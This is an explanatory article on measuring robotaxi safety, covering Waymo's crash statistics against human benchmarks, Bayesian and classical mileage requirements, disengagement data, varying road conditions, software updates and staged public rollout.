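An older paper shows how quickly such a record becomes informative. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered only 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. Its rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles corresponds to three crashes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.09 and 1.2. With 183 crashes, the interval is now 0.58 to 0.78. Only three serious-injury crashes are on record, so the estimate of their rate is as imprecise, in relative terms, as the 2023 estimate for all injury crashes.

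### Deaths

At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so at most three of the crashes in that category were fatal. The 95% upper bound on the death rate per 100 million miles would be 1.10 with no deaths, just above the human rate, 1.75 with one death, and 2.86 with three. Even if there were no deaths, the record on deaths alone is not yet enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

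The national rate is also only a rough guide to the rate on city streets. Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and the human death rate may vary as much between cities.

The injury figures could be used to estimate the reduction in deaths if deaths fell in proportion to injuries, but they may not have. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 97% for crashes that involve a single vehicle to 48% for crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo's crashes are therefore a different mixture from those of human drivers, and the usual ratio of deaths to injuries may not apply. The 95% reduction in serious crashes suggests that the worst crashes have fallen at least as much as the rest, but it is based on three events.

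### What a prior belief saves

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything an assessor knows before the cars start driving. Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to include some of it. They assume an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet an engineering goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. She is also certain that the rate is no lower than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. The 90% confidence might come from a simple guard that doesn't use machine learning.

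These are the death-free miles she needs before she can be 95% confident that the cars match human drivers. The middle row applies the same formula to a belief that Zhao and colleagues did not tabulate:

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| Classical test, no prior belief | 275 million |

In the worst case, all of her doubt falls on death rates just above the human rate. If she starts 90% confident that the cars meet the goal, her odds are 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, so the driving record has to roughly double them. If she starts 10% confident, it has to multiply them by 171. Her prior belief therefore reduces the miles needed only if she starts more than about 50% confident.

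It also doesn't reduce the miles needed when the claimed rate is close to the goal. Even at 90% confidence, she needs more miles than the classical test requires if the claimed rate is less than a third above the goal. No number of miles can support a claimed rate lower than the goal.

An assessor today would have trouble justifying 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's serious crashes are about 19 times rarer than the benchmark, with an interval of about 7 to 94 times, though deaths might have fallen further than serious injuries.

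A single death raises the mileage required by the formula from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, while the classical test's requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million. The formula's figure rises so much because the worst-case prior now places the trusted 90% at the lower limit of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death is so unlikely at that rate that it counts heavily against the belief that the cars meet their goal. The lower limit hardly mattered before the death but now matters most. If the assessor could justify raising it to one death in 10¹¹ miles, she would need about 710 million miles.

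Zhao and colleagues also consider a long record with 43 deaths. To claim a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, CBI requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. They defend the difference as in the interest of public safety. It follows fairly from what the assessor said, but she probably never took a rate of one in 10¹⁵ seriously, and she could avoid much of the extra mileage by stating beforehand how likely the rates in between are.

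### Takeovers by the human driver

Because deaths are so rare, people look for more frequent events to count. Companies that test cars with a safety driver can count disengagements, the occasions when control passes from the car to the driver. California publishes these figures, and they have tended to fall as the technology has improved.

Zhao and colleagues think the trend in disengagements is useful for planning tests. In earlier work they fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and predicted later ones quite well. But they reject the trend as evidence of safety, because the number of disengagements depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one misses a dangerous mistake that happens to have no consequences.

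Drivers also change their behaviour as the car improves. Suppose an early version makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and the driver catches 99 of them. A later version makes 50, but the driver has learned to trust it and catches only 25. Disengagements have fallen by about three quarters, but mistakes have fallen only by half. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements can also tell its drivers to intervene less.

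Even with a perfect count of failures, the model could be wrong about the latest update, and the prediction for that version is the one that matters. A downward trend in failures over many versions doesn't mean that every version was an improvement. If the latest update made the car much worse, the model would keep predicting improvement until the new failures were observed.

Zhao and colleagues see one legitimate use for the trend, as the basis for a prior belief in CBI. Anyone using it this way would first have to remove the spurious takeovers and add the dangerous situations that nobody noticed. They would also have to show that the model is correct about 99% of the time when it gives 99% confidence, which researchers have rarely tested.

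### Easy miles and hard miles

The analysis so far has counted every mile equally. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that a mile on an empty motorway is much weaker evidence than a mile in city traffic. He proposes a model that estimates a separate accident rate for each operating condition and how often each condition occurs, and updates both estimates as the vehicle is driven.

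In his main example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The accident rates are invented and far higher than real ones:

| Condition | Expected share of miles, before | After | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
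| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All miles | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The assessor becomes more optimistic about every condition but more pessimistic about the car overall, because the cars spent much more time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous one, and she now expects more of the future miles to be like that. If the share of each condition had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95. Her confidence that the rate is at most 2 per 1,000 miles drops from 41% to 36%. A single-rate model, given the same prior and the same 500 miles, raises this confidence to 56%, and CBI raises it to 54%.

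The pessimism is justified if ordinary passengers requested the trips, because the new mix is then evidence about future use. If engineers chose the difficult streets, the mix is not such evidence, and the assessor should keep her original shares. In Popov's example, the 500 miles outweigh a prior belief about the mix that had the weight of only 100 miles. He is rightly more worried about the reverse case, in which a company that tests mostly on easy roads can accumulate many miles that provide little evidence about hard ones.

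Popov concludes that CBI may not be conservative. Its guarantee holds only if the mix of driving conditions stays the same, an assumption Zhao and colleagues state, so the example shows what happens when that assumption fails. Popov's model also makes a questionable assumption, that success in one condition is no evidence about the others, whereas a single-rate model in effect treats it as equally good evidence about all of them. He accepts that the truth may lie in between and leaves that case for later work.

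### After an update

Roads change while a fleet accumulates miles, and companies also update the cars' software, so a long driving record usually covers several versions. Restarting the count after each update would discard nearly all of the record, while keeping every mile would require assuming that no update made the cars less safe.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, look for something in between. They define a claim that the new version is no worse than the old as a probability c that the new probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than the old one:

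P(pfd of new version ≤ pfd of old version) = c

Suppose the assessor is certain of this, so that c is 1. It is optimistic for her to use her beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one and update on the new version's tests, although doing so seems cautious.

In one example, the old version's pfd is equally likely to be 10⁻² or 10⁻⁵, and the new version handles 1,000 demands without a failure. A version with a pfd of 10⁻² would almost certainly have failed, so reusing the old version's prior gives an expected pfd of about 10⁻⁵. But "no worse" also covers an update that only partly improved a bad old version, say to a pfd of 1.3 × 10⁻³. Such a version has more than a one-in-four chance of passing the test. Allowing for this possibility, the expected pfd could be as high as 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, almost 30 times the first estimate.

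The conservative alternative builds in this possibility. It keeps the old distribution for low pfds and moves all the probability above a certain point down to that point, which is the most damaging place for a version that has survived the tests. Littlewood and colleagues work through an old version with an expected pfd of 10⁻³. The second column below applies ordinary Bayesian updating to the same distribution:

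| Failure-free demands on the new version | Old distribution reused | Worst case, certainly no worse | Worst case, 90% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The gap grows as testing continues, and after 100,000 demands the reused prior is too optimistic by a factor of three. With 90% confidence in the improvement, the expected pfd cannot fall below 8.6 × 10⁻⁵, however many tests the new version passes.

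Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, discuss several kinds of evidence that can support a value of c. The strongest comes from a change that only adds protection. If engineers leave a system unchanged and add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one failed too. A repair gives weaker support, limited by how often similar repairs have made things worse. Retraining a neural network is closer to a repair than to an added monitor.

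Zhao and colleagues ask what this means for road vehicles, and the same mathematics covers a new version of the software and a move to a new city. Their assessor has seen 69 million death-free miles with the old version, which was just enough to claim the human death rate. For the same claim about the new version she needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
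|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed to assess the new version from scratch because the fresh assessment started with 90% confidence that the version met the engineering goal. Here, the assessor's only stated belief about the new version is that it is probably no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues let her state both beliefs. Even then, if she is less confident in the improvement than in the goal, the exact strength of her belief in the improvement does not affect the miles required.

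They also find that a longer record of success with the old version can lower confidence in the new one. In one set of examples, with 90% confidence in the goal and 95% in the improvement, the old version's miles raise confidence in the new version until there are around 500 million of them, and further success lowers it. This happens because the assessor's statements leave open the possibility that the old version is nearly perfect and the update made it worse, and a very long record makes a nearly perfect old version more likely. Evidence about the most damage an update could do would limit this effect, as a backup claim does.

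The belief that a new environment is no harder than the old one can also be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the European rocket Ariane 5, whose makers reused an inertial guidance unit that had worked on Ariane 4 but misjudged how the new flights would differ.

### Releasing the cars in stages

If nobody can show before release that a car is safe enough, the remaining option is to release a few cars, monitor them, and expand as the record grows. Waymo has roughly followed this pattern. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024. eWeek reports that weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

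A hypothetical example illustrates what the stages achieve. Suppose a new robotaxi fleet has a 90% chance of being a hundred times safer than human drivers and a 10% chance of being ten times more dangerous. Over a billion miles, the fleet would be involved in about 0.1 deaths in the first case and about 109 in the second. If nobody intervened, the expected number of deaths would be 11, the same as for human drivers. If the company withdrew the cars after the first death, the expected number would be about 0.2.

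Withdrawal takes time, though, so the first fleet has to be small. A fleet of dangerous cars driving 10 million miles a day would add about one death for every day of delay, compared with about one every three years for a fleet driving 10,000 miles a day.

Stages give much less protection against a car that is only moderately dangerous. A car twice as dangerous as a human driver has an 11% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. Injuries give an earlier warning. In five million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and a car twice as dangerous would have about 38, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

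The main objection is that the public bears the early risk. The company and its passengers choose to take part in the trial, but pedestrians and cyclists in the first few cities have not agreed to take part, and they face the car when the least is known about it. People in later cities benefit from the testing done in the first ones.

Supporters can answer that the same people already face risk from human drivers. At current rates, human drivers would have 377 injury crashes in 100 million miles and Waymo's cars would have 67, so delaying the service would also have led to injuries. But nobody knew those rates when the service opened. A better test is whether the early risk, including uncertainty about the car's safety, exceeds the risk of the driving it replaces. In the invented example the two are equal, because a 10% chance that the car is ten times as dangerous as a human driver contributes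 the same expected risk as a human driver. If that chance were 20%, the first miles would carry twice the human risk, and it would be hard to justify allowing even a small fleet on public streets.

The bargain also depends on someone outside the company monitoring the record. IIHS says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. If another company's crashes double, a regulator cannot tell whether its cars drove more miles or crashed more often per mile.
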